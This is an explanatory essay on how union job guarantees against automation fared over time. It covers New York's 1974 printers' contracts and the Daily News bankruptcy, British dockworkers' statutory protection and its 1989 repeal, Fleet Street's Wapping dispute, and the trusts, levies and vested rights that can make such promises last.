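New York Typographical Union No. 6, known as "Big Six," was the largest local of the International Typographical Union (ITU). By 1962, non-union papers such as the *Los Angeles Times* were rushing to install typesetting computers. New York's publishers made a more modest request, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012), to set stock-market and financial tables from punched tape supplied by the news agencies. They also disliked the printers' right to reset advertisements and tables that an outside shop had already set. Such practices cost them $1.2 million a year.

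Bertram Powers, the local's president, demanded a raise of $98 a week, and the publishers offered $9.20. He had lowered his demand to $38 by the early hours of December 8, 1962, when he called a strike against the four papers he thought financially sound. The other owners locked out their printers in solidarity with those four. The stoppage lasted 114 days, partly because ITU members across the country voted 62,913 to 21,869 to pay 3 percent of their earnings into the strike fund.

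The settlement raised pay by $12.63 a week and shortened the workweek. The publishers could install the tape-driven machines but had to share the savings with the unions. Pacific Coast shipping employers had avoided such an open-ended commitment by paying a fixed sum.

The strike also hurt the newspapers that employed the printers. After it ended, the *Herald Tribune* sold 92,000 fewer copies, and its annual payroll was $1.26 million higher. By May 1967, four of the seven papers had disappeared. In *Vanity Fair*'s view, the strike helped to kill them, though radio and television were already taking their advertising.

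In 1965 the Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, and four other unions tentatively accepted a raise of $10.50 spread over two years. Time's *Newspapers* reports that Powers held out for more and that another long strike seemed likely for a few days before the two sides settled. The big New York papers still could not freely automate their composing rooms.

By 1973 the new machines were good enough to replace printers. That September, Powers disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show and look at photocomposition equipment. A salesman told him it would make union printers irrelevant. When the union struck the *Daily News* the following May, the paper could print two million copies a day without the printers. In *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, a 1981 interview from History Matters, *Daily News* printer Helen Zalph recalled that members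 of other unions crossed the picket line, that some of them did the printers' work, and that it was unclear whether the strikers would ever get back in.

The publishers still had reasons to make a deal. The *Times* went on using Linotypes until 1978, so a strike there could probably have done more damage than at the *News*. The *News* had needed help from members of other unions and could not count on it indefinitely. A job guarantee also required little cash at the start, because the publishers were already paying the printers and would save money as they left. The printers were in a weaker position than the Pacific Coast dockworkers, who had obtained money in advance while they could still close every port, and they settled for a promise.

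They voted by dropping white or black marbles. The result was 1,009 to 41 in favor, according to Time's *The Press*.

### What the 1974 contracts exchanged

The New York contract ran for 11 years. It let the *Times* and the *Daily News* introduce any technology they liked in exchange for guaranteeing their current printers lifetime employment, according to the federal court ruling *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (McKenna, 1992). The guarantee covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times* (History of Information, *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*).

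On paper, the guarantee had two features that the dockworkers' guarantees lacked. Zalph understood that it would continue after the 11-year contract ended, whereas the Pacific Coast ban on layoffs applies only during each contract. A successor clause also required anyone who bought the *Daily News* to take over the guarantee.

The printers gave up the future of their craft, since the publishers could now shrink the composing room by not replacing those who left. McKenna quotes the *Times* itself, which in 1974 predicted "a slow slide into oblivion" for the union.

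The union also kept its jurisdiction over typesetting work, but found it hard to enforce. In the old composing room, Zalph said, printers chased off anyone else who touched metal type. By 1981 reporters had terminals connected to the same computer. They were not supposed to proofread or correct copy there, but the printers could not see whether they did. She estimated that half the printers had gone since the new system arrived and that those who remained together did almost double the work, which would be nearly four times as much per printer.

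Printers at the *Washington Post* signed a similar contract the same year, which ran for six years. The paper then had about 1,000 printers on its payroll filling some 700 regular positions. The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) reports that about a fifth of those with regular positions took a buyout at the start, leaving about 800 printers. The printers who took the buyout got their money before the new system was complete, while those who stayed relied on the publisher's promise.

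### Why the *Daily News* wanted to end its guarantee

The guarantee at the *Daily News* survived the end of the 11-year term and one change of owner. In 1990 the paper's owner, the Tribune Company, sought concessions from its unions. This led to a five-month stoppage involving ten of the eleven unions, and the paper lost $800,000 a day. Tribune then paid the British publisher Robert Maxwell about $60 million to take the paper, according to the bankruptcy judge's later opinion in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (Brozman, 1992). Maxwell meant to use the money to induce employees to leave. His company also took over the printers' guarantee, as the successor clause required.

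Maxwell died in late 1991 and his businesses collapsed. That December the paper filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court protects it from its creditors. The paper had $8 million in cash and expected to lose about $7.2 million in 1992.

Eighteen years after the union approved the 1974 contract, 167 printers still held its guarantee of lifetime jobs. Their average age was 58½, and some could expect to stay until 2012. Their pay and benefits cost $9.3 million a year.

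Brozman pointed out that this was over $2 million more than the projected loss. The comparison overstates the burden, because the paper would still have had to pay someone to do some of the printers' work. The union's own accountant put the cost of each unneeded printer at $61,725 a year. Multiplying that by the number of unneeded printers in each staffing estimate gives a better measure of the burden.

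| Who made the estimate | Printers needed | Printers not needed | Yearly cost of those not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The union | 108 | 59 | $3.6 million |
| The *Daily News*, as it then operated | 95 | 72 | $4.4 million |
| The creditors' consultants, if other departments took over some tasks | 67 | 100 | $6.2 million |
| The *Daily News*, after modest investment | 40 | 127 | $7.8 million |

On the union's figure, the guarantee accounted for about half the projected loss. On the paper's lowest figure, it accounted for all of it.

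No buyer would accept the guarantee. The newspaper group Hollinger refused it, and so did a group of investors. The last bidder was Mortimer Zuckerman, a property developer who owned *U.S. News & World Report*. His chief negotiator said that about $1.5 million of new equipment could eliminate the need for printers. A principal in the firm representing Hollinger later said Hollinger could have allowed the guarantees if it had seen solid signs that it could reach the staffing it wanted, perhaps through buyouts.

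The successor clause had worked in 1991, when a solvent seller paid the buyer to take the paper with its obligations. But it could not force anyone to buy a paper that was running out of money, and by the fall of 1992 it was driving buyers away. If the paper closed, the printers would lose their jobs anyway.

### The last offers

In the 1980s, judges let a bankrupt typesetting company, Royal Composing Room, reject its contract with Local 6 after the union refused to negotiate. This time the union made concessions almost immediately. The two sides bargained over weekly shifts, which the table converts to full-time jobs at five shifts per job.

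| Date in October 1992 | Jobs guaranteed | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, *Daily News* | None that a buyer would have to honor | Other contract terms kept for those still employed |
| 14th, union | 108, then 85 in 1996, 60 in 1999 and 40 in 2002 | Cash buyouts, early retirement benefits, three years of pension and welfare contributions |
| 15th, *Daily News* and Zuckerman | 80, then 60 when a new printing plant opened, falling to 30 over the next three years | "5 + 5": five years added to a printer's age and five to his service in calculating early retirement |
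| 19th, union | 108, then faster cuts to 40 | "5 + 5" tentatively accepted, buyouts still open |
| 21st, union | 100, then 70, then further cuts to 40 | "6 + 6" and $10,000 for each person retiring, no buyouts |
| Late on the 21st, Zuckerman | 80, then 60 when the plant opened, 30 a year later and 15 a year after that | $1 million for the pension and welfare fund, no "5 + 5" |

In its first proposal, the union had already given up lifetime jobs for all its members. It wanted to pay older members to leave, and based its opening figure on how many were 62 or older. Zuckerman started from the amount of work he expected to have. He dropped "5 + 5" because he thought it might cost anywhere from $3 million to $10 million. His final offer included 15 jobs that would last for the rest of a 13-year contract, and he estimated that the whole offer would cost $30 million. The union turned it down the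 day before the court hearing.

### Section 1113 and the three rulings

A company in bankruptcy can ask a court to let it "reject" a contract. If the court agrees, the company can stop carrying out the contract, and the other side gets a claim for damages, which usually ranks with the company's other debts. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that companies could also reject collective agreements, subject to some limits. Congress responded within months by adding Section 1113 to the Bankruptcy Code, which made it harder to reject a collective agreement.

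Under Section 1113, the employer must first propose changes to the union, supply the best available information and meet with it in good faith. The court may then approve rejection only if the employer shows three things:

- Its proposal contained only changes necessary for the reorganization, and treated everyone affected fairly.
- The union refused the proposal without good cause.
- The balance of the equities, meaning fairness in light of the company's chances of recovery, clearly favors rejection.

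Brozman approved the rejection in October 1992. She found that no one would finance or buy the paper if the guarantee stayed in place, and that all 1,850 employees would then lose their jobs. To judge fairness, she compared how much each group's paid workforce had shrunk since September 1990. The printers' had shrunk by 13 percent, while the other groups' had shrunk by between 21 percent (machinists and electricians) and 58 percent (managers). The printers had lost fewer people because of their guarantee, and this now counted against them. McKenna later noted that hardly anyone disputed that the printers' jobs had become obsolete because their union had let in the machines in 1974.

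The union argued that the court should consider how much the buyer could afford. Brozman called this "senseless," because the legal question was whether the business could survive. Her view makes it easier to rescue a failing company, but it also lets a wealthy buyer acquire one without a promise that the buyer could afford to keep.

When deciding whether to cancel the legal promise made to the printers, the judge also considered whether they might strike. She thought the other unions were unlikely to support them, because eight had already settled with Zuckerman. Without that support, the paper could probably survive a stoppage using the technology available to him. The printers had given up their ability to stop the paper in exchange for that promise.

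In early December, McKenna reversed the rejection. He agreed that Section 1113 covered the sale of a business and that the paper had met the other two requirements. But he thought Brozman had misunderstood good cause, which in his view depended on how the parties had bargained. The printers had offered to give up their guarantee and had made repeated concessions. Zuckerman had then withdrawn his own early retirement offer just before the hearing, leaving them no real chance to respond. McKenna wrote that even a threat to close the paper did not excuse this.

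The federal appeals court reversed him later that month. Cardamone (1992), in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc*, conceded that Brozman might have defined good cause too narrowly, but found no clear error in her view of the facts. He reasoned that unions and employers often bargain against deadlines and that ten hours was enough time to answer an offer. His ruling was conditional on the offers still open on December 17 remaining open, including "5 + 5," which Zuckerman had restored by then.

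McKenna's account of the bargaining is persuasive, but his remedy depended on the buyer continuing to negotiate, and the buyer, Zuckerman, had threatened to withdraw. The rulings may have differed fairly little in practice, because Cardamone's condition restored the printers' benefit whose withdrawal had troubled McKenna. In 2012, bankruptcy judges still cited the Second Circuit's *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) in cases involving the airline companies AMR and Pinnacle.

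### What the printers received

Cardamone's ruling left the printers with an offer of 80 jobs, shrinking to 15 over about four years, plus early retirement credits and $1 million for their pension and welfare fund. Only about one in eleven printers would keep a long-term guarantee. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New York Daily News Faces a Possible Union Boycott*, the printers' union reached an agreement with Zuckerman that provided for layoffs and gave up staff positions.

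Suing for damages would probably have brought the printers less. The newspaper argued that their claim should cover no more than one year, and its ordinary creditors expected to recover 13 to 18 cents on the dollar. At that rate, a claim for a full year's pay and benefits would have yielded $1.2 million to $1.7 million, or at most about $10,000 per printer. The union believed it was entitled to a larger claim that would be paid before other debts, but the judges did not rule on this.

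Other crafts did better in the same sale. Cardamone reports that the pressmen, who ran the presses, got a modest wage increase, and the drivers got bonuses for reducing the number of unsold papers returned. This was partly catching up, since both groups had already taken much deeper job cuts than the printers, but Zuckerman also still needed people to print and deliver his newspaper.

Zuckerman completed the purchase in January 1993. About 170 of the 540 employees covered by the Newspaper Guild lost their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerman Takes Over N.Y. Paper*. Fitzgerald reports in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* that by that fall Zuckerman was calling the paper profitable. But he had cut the Guild staff and won lower prices for newsprint, so the reported profit does not prove that the paper could have afforded the guarantee.

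The case is weak evidence that employers break their word once workers lose leverage. The owners of the *Daily News* kept the printers on while the paper lost more than $100 million over a decade, and they asked a court for relief only when the money was nearly gone. The case is better evidence that a lifetime job guarantee depends on the company's ability to pay. The printers had no separate fund like the one Pacific Coast dockworkers obtained in 1960. The bankruptcy would not have threatened money already in such a fund.

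### Where the guarantee held, and where employers bought it out

The *New York Times* stayed in business and seems to have honored the same guarantee for as long as it applied. The paper had 810 of the printers it covered in 1974. By 2012, according to *Vanity Fair*, only one was still on the payroll.

The *Washington Post* offered its printers buyouts every two or three years to get them to leave sooner. The guarantee gave each printer bargaining power, because the *Post* could not simply lay off anyone who refused. About 500 printers remained when the paper retired its last Linotype in October 1980, and all of them had retrained to paste up pages. Their second ten-year agreement expired in late 2000, and the last of them accepted severance packages soon after. Some of the paper's former printers moved into jobs that the Newspaper Guild represented.

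Detroit's newspapers tried to cancel their printers' guarantees after a long strike that the unions ended in February 1997. The publishers refused to take back seven printers over 65, claiming that a 1974 contract had set an age limit. They also argued that the union could not challenge the firing of nine others because the contract had already expired. According to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which had absorbed the ITU, a federal judge declined to void the guarantees and ruled that a right to arbitration could survive a contract's expiration when the dispute arose under that contract. The CWA also reports that a new ten-year agreement then offered about 90 printers with guarantees $70,000 each to retire early, plus free health coverage for five years or until age 70, whichever came first.

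Buyouts are less voluntary when the employer can make staying unpleasant. The *Chicago Sun-Times* had promised 96 printers their full wage rate until they resigned, retired, died, became permanently disabled or were fired for cause. But from January 1997, it could transfer them to other work at the same pay. According to CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*, the paper announced that it would move 15 of them into door-to-door sales, and offered buyouts of $53,104 plus contributions to health insurance. At least 15 printers, aged 50 to 74, went into sales, and another 15 took the buyout. Only five moved to platemaking and engraving, although the paper had many openings there that suited the printers' skills. It hired younger workers for the other openings.

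The sales work meant working in extreme weather and in neighborhoods considered unsafe. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates discrimination at work, found reasonable cause to believe that the paper was trying to make older workers quit. The finding opened the way to conciliation and, if that failed, a lawsuit. It was not a ruling, though the union called it one. The printers' contract protected their wages but not the kind of work they did, so they had to turn to a law against age discrimination.

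In Vancouver, the wording of the guarantee favored the workers. Pacific Newspaper Group, which published the *Sun* and the *Province*, planned to close its printing plant in January 2015 and lay off five press operators. In 1977, their union had negotiated a guarantee of some form of employment for as long as the company ran either a print shop or a publication. The company was still publishing newspapers, so an arbitrator ruled that closing the plant did not end its obligation. Unifor's *Arbitrator overturns five layoffs at Pacific Newspaper Group*, the union's own account, reports that he awarded the five between $3 million and $5 million, an average of at least $600,000 each.

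The award was many times larger than the buyouts in Detroit and Chicago. The circumstances differed too much for a precise comparison, but a publisher has good reason to offer more to buy out a guarantee if it knows an arbitrator can enforce it. Only five people were left, so the company could also lose the case without endangering the newspapers.

### The *Boston Globe*'s guarantees in 2009

The *Boston Globe*'s largest job guarantee covered reporters, advertising staff and office workers in the Newspaper Guild. They won it in 1994 in place of a broader ban on layoffs. Jordan (2009), a former president and chief negotiator of the Guild unit, recalls that it applied to nearly 700 full-time employees hired before 1992. In return, the union accepted lower pay for new advertising and business staff and let the paper contract out some work if nobody lost a job as a direct result.

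If the paper suffered a "dramatic and apparently irreversible downturn," the union and the employer would meet to discuss shortening the list of protected employees. The union could propose other savings, and if they failed to agree, the matter would go to arbitration. The clause was sensible because it allowed for hard times without leaving the decision to the employer.

In April 2009 the New York Times Company, which had bought the *Globe* in 1993, threatened to close it within 30 days unless the unions gave up $20 million and the job guarantees. The *Globe* was on course to lose $85 million that year. More than 400 workers across its unions had guarantees, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Two major Globe unions OK contracts* (2009). Jordan complained that the owners had virtually ignored the procedure for a downturn. He was not neutral, but the threat did make the procedure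 much less useful, because an arbitrator could decide who stayed on the list, but the clause he describes did not require the company to keep publishing.

On June 8 the Guild's members rejected the company's terms by 277 to 265, and the company immediately cut their pay by 23 percent (Goodman, *Boston Globe's Largest Union Approves New Contract*, 2009). Six weeks later they accepted a similar package by 366 to 179. It cut pay by about 6 percent, compared with more than 8 percent under the rejected terms, but it also ended the lifetime job guarantee for about 170 people (WBUR, *Globe Editor*, 2009).

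The votes also show a weakness in guarantees that cover only people already employed. The Guild represented about 700 people at the *Globe* in 2009, according to WBUR, so roughly three-quarters had no guarantee to lose. They could reduce their own pay cut by giving up their colleagues' protection. How each group voted is unknown, and many people with guarantees may have feared closure more than layoffs. But the balance of interests had changed since 1994, when most of the unit's employees had the guarantee.

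The New York Times Company forced an end to the guarantees in Boston while at least one printer in New York still had his. The reason was probably cost more than the company's attitude to promises. By 2009 the New York guarantee covered very few people, while the one in Boston covered hundreds at a paper that was losing a lot of money.

The table summarizes the newspaper cases.

| Guarantee | Year granted | Test | Outcome |
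|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* printers | 1974 | Attrition over nearly four decades | One covered printer still employed in 2012 |
| *Washington Post* printers | 1974 | Repeated buyouts | Last printers took severance after late 2000 |
| *Daily News* printers | 1974 | Bankruptcy, 1991–92 | Courts ended it, leaving an offer of 80 jobs falling to 15 |
| Detroit newspaper printers | By 1974, on the publishers' account | Strike and lawsuit, 1990s | Judge declined to void it; about 90 printers offered $70,000 each |
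| *Chicago Sun-Times* printers | By 1997 | Transfers to door-to-door sales | Federal agency found reasonable cause to suspect age discrimination |
| Vancouver press operators | 1977 | Closure of printing plant | Arbitrator upheld it and awarded $3–5 million to five people |
| *Boston Globe* Guild members | 1994 | Threat to close the paper, 2009 | Members voted to give it up |

Employers who could still pay either kept the guarantee or paid to end it. In the two cases where printers clearly lost, the owners could credibly say the paper would otherwise close. These cases are not a random sample. A guarantee that lasts until the printers retire attracts less attention than one that ends in court, so the true record may be better than the table shows.

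### The union's decline

Membership in the ITU, Local 6's parent union, fell from a peak of about 120,000 in the late 1960s to about 45,000 by 1986, when it merged with the Communications Workers of America. The American Postal Worker reported in 2003 that the printing and publishing part of that union had fewer than half that number.

The job guarantees cannot explain most of this decline. Computers replaced typesetters at papers with and without such agreements, and a union that refused to sign might have lost its members sooner. But the New York contract left the local with little hope of rebuilding its membership by bringing younger printers into the composing room. With each retirement, the union lost a dues-paying member and the remaining printers had fewer people to defend their guarantee.

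Joining a larger union partly made up for that. The Detroit and Chicago printers who went to court or to a federal agency in the 1990s did so through locals of the Communications Workers, which had other dues-paying members. At the *Daily News*, by contrast, Brozman doubted that the other newspaper unions would back the printers, even though Local 6 threatened a boycott.

In 2003, the Washington local that had signed the *Post* contract still existed, but it no longer had a contract at the paper. Its several hundred members worked at the Government Printing Office and at print shops around Washington and Baltimore.

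## What happened in Britain, where dock jobs were protected by law?

In Britain, an act of Parliament protected dockworkers' jobs, so their union did not have to win the protection again every few years. The National Dock Labour Scheme began in 1947 and lasted 42 years. Parliament then abolished it within three months. British newspaper printers had no such law and, unlike New York's printers, never reached a lasting settlement over new technology.

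### How the scheme worked

The scheme continued wartime controls, under which dockers who reported for all 11 turns a week received a minimum wage. Mankelow (1996), in *The effects of the 1980s employment legislation in Britain*, notes that it applied to only 84 of the 319 ports that employed dockers, but these included all the largest. Only about 1,200 of Britain's more than 90,000 dockers worked outside the scheme.

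Both dockers and employers had to register. *From 'docker' to 'terminal operator'* (Howson, 2004) explains that only registered dockers could load, unload, move or store other people's cargo in or near a scheme port. An employer who used anyone else without permission committed a crime. A national board and about twenty local boards ran the scheme, with equal numbers of seats for unions and employers. The local boards controlled the number of registered men and disciplined them, but rarely removed anyone from the register. When there was no work, a levy on employers funded the dockers' guaranteed minimum pay.

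Most hiring was casual until 1967, when the government began assigning each docker to a permanent employer. Containers arrived at almost the same time. In June 1968 the *American Lancer* became the first purpose-built container ship to berth at Tilbury, downriver from London. Fifteen men unloaded and reloaded it in 13 hours, according to Howson, while a conventional cargo would have taken 176 men four or five days.

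### The Aldington–Jones settlement

A docker whose employer closed went onto a "temporary unattached register" of men without permanent employers. In 1972 a committee led by Lord Aldington, chairman of the Port of London Authority, and Jack Jones, head of the Transport and General Workers' Union, proposed finding these men permanent employers and paying older and unfit dockers to leave. The union's delegates rejected the proposals, and a strike stopped the ports. A minister complained in Parliament that only 38 of the 84 delegates had voted to reject them (Hansard, 1972).

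The settlement that followed the strike ruled out compulsory redundancy, the British term for dismissing people because their jobs no longer exist. If a firm closed, other employers in the port had to take on its dockers at full pay, and the port authority had to take on the rest. Employers could reduce the number of dockers only by paying men to leave, largely with public money.

This promise was made by agreement, not statute, but the statute made it hard to evade. An employer needed the local board's permission to shed dockers, and the union held half the board's seats. Employers also could not replace dockers with unregistered workers.

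Many dockers took the money. By March 1973, 2,692 had left in Liverpool and Birkenhead, more than a quarter of the total, and the two ports were short of 1,080 men on an average day (Hansard, 1973). Howson found that in London the payments tended to attract younger men, who could find other work. By 1978, nearly a third of the Port of London Authority's dockers were fit only for limited duties.

### Fewer dockers, and new ports outside the scheme

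Howson's figures from the national board show how far the register shrank.

| Year | Registered dockers, all scheme ports | Registered dockers, London |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 74,471 | 29,912 |
| 1965 | 63,615 | 25,309 |
| 1970 | 44,588 | 16,573 |
| 1975 | 31,884 | 9,825 |
| 1980 | 23,110 | 5,793 |
| 1985 | 11,892 | 2,648 |
| 1988 | 9,530 | 1,759 |

The number of registered dockers fell by 70 percent between 1975 and 1988. Employers could not make dockers redundant against their will, so they had to be paid to leave. By 1989 taxpayers had contributed over £420 million to severance since the early 1970s, and another £350 million to keep certain ports going, according to Hansard (1989).

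Meanwhile, trade was moving to ports outside the scheme. Felixstowe, on the east coast, was just a wharf in 1947 but became Britain's largest container port. In the late 1960s the scheme ports handled over 90 percent of the country's trade. By 1989 ports outside the scheme handled 30 percent of it by volume and half by value, and employed fewer than 4,000 dockers. These ports could buy container equipment without having to support surplus dockers.

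The scheme was only partly responsible. Howson describes shipping companies leaving for Felixstowe and Rotterdam to escape strikes and staffing rules. But El-Sahli and Upward (2017), in *Off the Waterfront*, point out that the old docks of London and Liverpool did not suit container ships and had poor land connections. Trade was also shifting toward Europe, which favored east coast ports whether or not they were in the scheme.

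Dockers also claimed the work of packing containers with goods from several owners, which employers had moved to depots away from the water. A Labour government passed a law in 1976 that would have extended the scheme to more workplaces. It redrafted its plans the next year after what Commercial Motor's *New draft for dock labour* (1977) called "savage attacks" in Parliament. The extension never took effect, so the scheme protected dockers in the listed ports but could not stop cargo from being handled elsewhere.

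### Was the scheme wasteful, or a safeguard against casual labor?

Norman Fowler, the Conservative employment secretary, said the scheme added about 20 percent to labor costs. In the debate recorded in Hansard as *Dock Work Bill*, he complained that when a cargo needed skills that dockers lacked, employers had to pay specialists to unload it and dockers to watch. He also counted 3,569 strikes by registered dockers between 1967 and 1987, more than three a week.

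Michael Meacher, Labour's employment spokesman, replied that output per docker in scheme ports had risen by 730 percent in 20 years. Containers would have raised output a great deal under any system, so the increase does not show that the scheme was efficient. Meacher also said that administering the scheme accounted for 1.5 pence of the £7 to £15 that ports charged per tonne, but that figure leaves out the pay of idle men. On the other side, a Conservative MP protested that unions at Hull wanted 23 men for cranes that 12 operated at Grimsby. Both ports were in the scheme, so the scheme alone could not have caused the difference.

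Industrial relations had improved by then. Reviewing 1986, the chairman of the port employers' association said that dock strikes were at their "lowest-ever level", as quoted by Mankelow. But between 1985 and 1987, Scheme ports still lost nearly three times as many days per worker to strikes as the rest of industry.

The scheme's defenders saw its main purpose as preventing employers from going back to hiring men by the day. Ships still arrived irregularly, and Meacher argued that a firm with permanent staff would lose business to one that paid dockers only when it needed them. Companies employing 93 percent of registered dockers promised not to bring back casual labor, but Meacher did not believe them. He said employers had made the same promise in 1970 and within 18 months had tried to return men from two failed firms to the temporary register.

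Fowler answered that modern equipment needed trained, permanent crews, and that there was hardly any casual work at Felixstowe and Dover, which were outside the scheme. Those two ports were good evidence about large, busy ports, but a small port with a few ships a week had more reason to hire by the day.

### The repeal

The Port of London Authority began lobbying to abolish the scheme in 1983, after years of heavy debt. By 1989 many scheme ports were doing well. Profits at Associated British Ports, the largest employer, rose by 46 percent in 1987. That year a minister told the Commons that the government did not intend to abolish the scheme during that Parliament.

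Fowler announced the scheme's abolition on April 6, 1989, without consulting the union, and presented a bill the next day. The *Dock Work Act 1989* (1989) became law on July 3 and ended the scheme that day. The union had refused to discuss abolition, and in 1987 its national docks secretary had threatened a national strike over even an amendment to the scheme. Meacher said the union would have accepted changes as part of a wider ports policy, but the government did not test this.

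A docker made redundant in the first 18 months would receive £5,000 plus £2,000 for each year of service, up to £35,000. In the next 18 months the limit would fall to £20,000. The government and the employer would normally each pay half. Labour proposed £6,000 plus £3,000 a year with no fixed limit, which would have given a man with 15 years' service £51,000, according to Hansard's *Compensation for former registered dock workers*.

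The union could not strike against the bill itself, because the Conservatives had outlawed political strikes. It instead asked the employers for a national agreement to replace the scheme. They refused, saying such an agreement would be the scheme under another name. The union then held a strike ballot, but the employers went to court, and the delay forced the union to hold a second ballot. An employment tribunal later concluded that the Port of London Authority had meant the court case to last until the first ballot's mandate expired.

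The strike finally began a week after the scheme ended, when dockers no longer had its protection against dismissal. The law also barred dockers at Felixstowe and other non-scheme ports from joining them. The strike collapsed within weeks. By then the number of dockers in the former scheme ports had fallen from 9,319 to 4,830.

### What happened to the dockers and the ports

Ministers had budgeted £25 million, enough for 1,500 to 2,000 redundancies. By 1992 about 7,200 former registered dockers had left their jobs. Walley's parliamentary motion *Deregulation Of Ports* (1993) cites a Cardiff Business School estimate that abolition and compensation cost taxpayers £244 million.

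Meacher's prediction about casual labor proved right in many places. At Aberdeen, 174 dockers and fish porters lost their jobs within hours after the act passed, and employers immediately hired casual workers. The best evidence is a 1993 letter, quoted by Mankelow, in which the head of the port of Tilbury told his staff that "many ports turned to casual employment systems with reduced wages" when the scheme ended.

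Tilbury itself largely avoided casual labor at first, but it dismissed all 19 of its shop stewards, the dockers' elected union representatives. In a paper from early 1989, management had worried that a short strike might not "drain the fight out of many of the dockers". The government had promised dockers the same rights against unfair dismissal as other workers. In 1991 the tribunal found that the port had dismissed the stewards unfairly, but none got his job back. The usual maximum award was about £9,000, so an employer could afford to dismiss workers unfairly.

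An official 1993 study, which Mankelow also quotes, found savings from greater efficiency but little sign that they had reached importers and exporters. Where ports cut their charges, the benefit seemed to go to shipowners and those who controlled the cargo. The study found no appreciable effect on British output. Employment in the former scheme ports fell by 44 percent between 1988 and 1992, compared with 12 percent in other ports, and a recession contributed to the fall. Forecasters working for the employers had predicted 4,180 new jobs within five years.

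El-Sahli and Upward used linked census records to follow 361 men who were dockers in 1971, and compared them with manual workers of similar age, skill and location. In 1981, when employers still could not make them redundant, the dockers were 6.8 percentage points more likely to have a job. In 1991, 2001 and 2011 there was no statistically significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a gap of several points. The study did not measure pay. The comparison workers also did very badly, so the similar employment rates do not show that the dockers did well in the long run. But the dockers had kept their work through the years when containers did the most damage.

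### Did a law protect them better than a contract?

The scheme had advantages over a contract. It covered every employer of dockers in the listed ports, including new firms, and had no expiry date. Dockers could keep their jobs when a firm failed, because other firms had to take them, whereas the printers at New York's *Daily News* had to rely on one struggling paper.

Dockers in every scheme port lost their protection on the same day. They could not sue for breach of contract, and Parliament set their compensation. The promise against compulsory redundancy had lasted 17 years, about as long as the *Daily News* guarantee.

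The repeal is stronger evidence of a commitment problem than the *Daily News* case. Many ports were profitable, unlike the newspaper, and the number of protected dockers was falling every year. But these dockers had lost leverage because half the country's trade by value now went through ports where jobs were not protected, and dockers there could not lawfully support them. A national strike in 1972 had ended in a job guarantee, but the 1989 strike won nothing comparable. The government also had a political motive for the repeal, because it wanted to weaken unions generally. Protection by statute therefore exposes workers to political change as well as to their employers' interests.

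The register would have taken a long time to empty on its own. The average docker was about 47, so some could have stayed on it into the twenty-first century.

### Fleet Street and Wapping

In the mid-1970s London's national newspapers, known as Fleet Street, tried to negotiate the introduction of new technology with all their unions at once. The plan offered voluntary retirement, severance pay, better pensions and retraining. Union members voted it down, according to *Why Wapping*, a London Review of Books article by a former newspaper planner who had spent two years preparing for the change.

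The owners of *The Times* then suspended publication on November 30, 1978, to force the unions to accept uninterrupted production, smaller crews and new equipment. The main obstacle was a proposal to let journalists and advertising staff type straight into computers, according to The Press' *'Times' dispute drags* (1979). This would have eliminated much of the typesetters' work. Their union, the National Graphical Association, refused mediation because it considered the issue a matter of principle.

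The Times returned after a stoppage of almost a year that had cost its owners more than £30 million, according to Macau Daily Times' *1979 Times returns after year-long dispute*. The Spectator (1979) judged that the unions had called the owners' bluff. The printers kept control of typesetting but did not use this victory to obtain a lasting guarantee.

Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* in 1981. His company built a new plant at Wapping in east London and secretly trained people from outside the printing trade to run it. In talks over the plant, the unions wanted job guarantees, and the company wanted a legally binding agreement that banned strikes and the closed shop, a rule that only union members could hold certain jobs. The talks failed, and in January 1986 about 5,500 workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and printed its papers at Wapping.

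Its lawyers had advised that "the cheapest way would be to dismiss employees while participating in a strike". The dispute lasted about a year. The strikers eventually received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

A stoppage could have done Murdoch great harm. He was trying to buy six American television stations for $1.55 billion, and his London papers supplied much of the profit that lenders were counting on. But the printers could no longer cause one. In 1979 their union was able to stop *The Times* being printed as far away as Frankfurt. By 1986 the company had a plant it could run without the printers, and new laws restricted picketing and put union funds at risk.

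The planner thought the printers had wasted their chance in the 1970s. He had worked on the plan for management, but later events support his view about the younger printers. A man of 55 who voted against the plan could have worked under the old rules for nearly ten more years and then retired, but a man of 35 was only about 45 when the strike at Wapping began. New York's printers, who had accepted the machines, still had their guarantees that year.

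Not every Fleet Street printer left on Murdoch's terms. A 1988 agreement at Express Newspapers gave members of the National Graphical Association up to £50,000 in severance. A year later, the most a redundant docker could get from the government's scheme was £35,000.

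## What can make a guarantee outlast the leverage that won it?

A guarantee can outlast workers' power to stop production if something else makes the employer keep it. Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that prevents or penalizes breaking a promise. Unions have relied on money held in trust, levies on what the machines handle, rights that belong to named people, statutes, and company shares or board votes. Some have also kept control of work the employer cannot do without, so they can bargain again instead of depending on the old promise.

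### Money now, a levy, or wages

A trust protects workers because the money in it no longer belongs to the employer. Trustees hold it for the workers, and a court can stop them from spending it on anything else. The Pacific Coast fund of 1960 worked much like this, although the employers paid into it in installments. A trust can still run short, because the two sides fix the amount before they know how much work the machines will eliminate, and because the trustees may lose money on their investments.

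A levy on each unit the machines handle, such as the Atlantic coast's container royalty, requires little cash at the start and raises more as output grows. The union can check the payments against shipping records and take disputes to arbitration. But a levy raises less if cargo moves to ports that don't charge it, and inflation erodes a rate fixed in dollars. The levy also ends with the contract unless the union can renew it.

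An employer can instead guarantee wages to named people until they retire, resign or die. They or their union can enforce the promise before an arbitrator or a judge. The strongest version is a vested right, which the person keeps whatever happens to the contract, so a later majority of union members should not be able to vote it away. The guarantees at the *Boston Globe* evidently were not vested. Even a vested right to wages is worth little once the employer has no money. The wording also matters, since the *Chicago Sun-Times* could keep its printers' pay intact and still send them out to sell subscriptions door to door.

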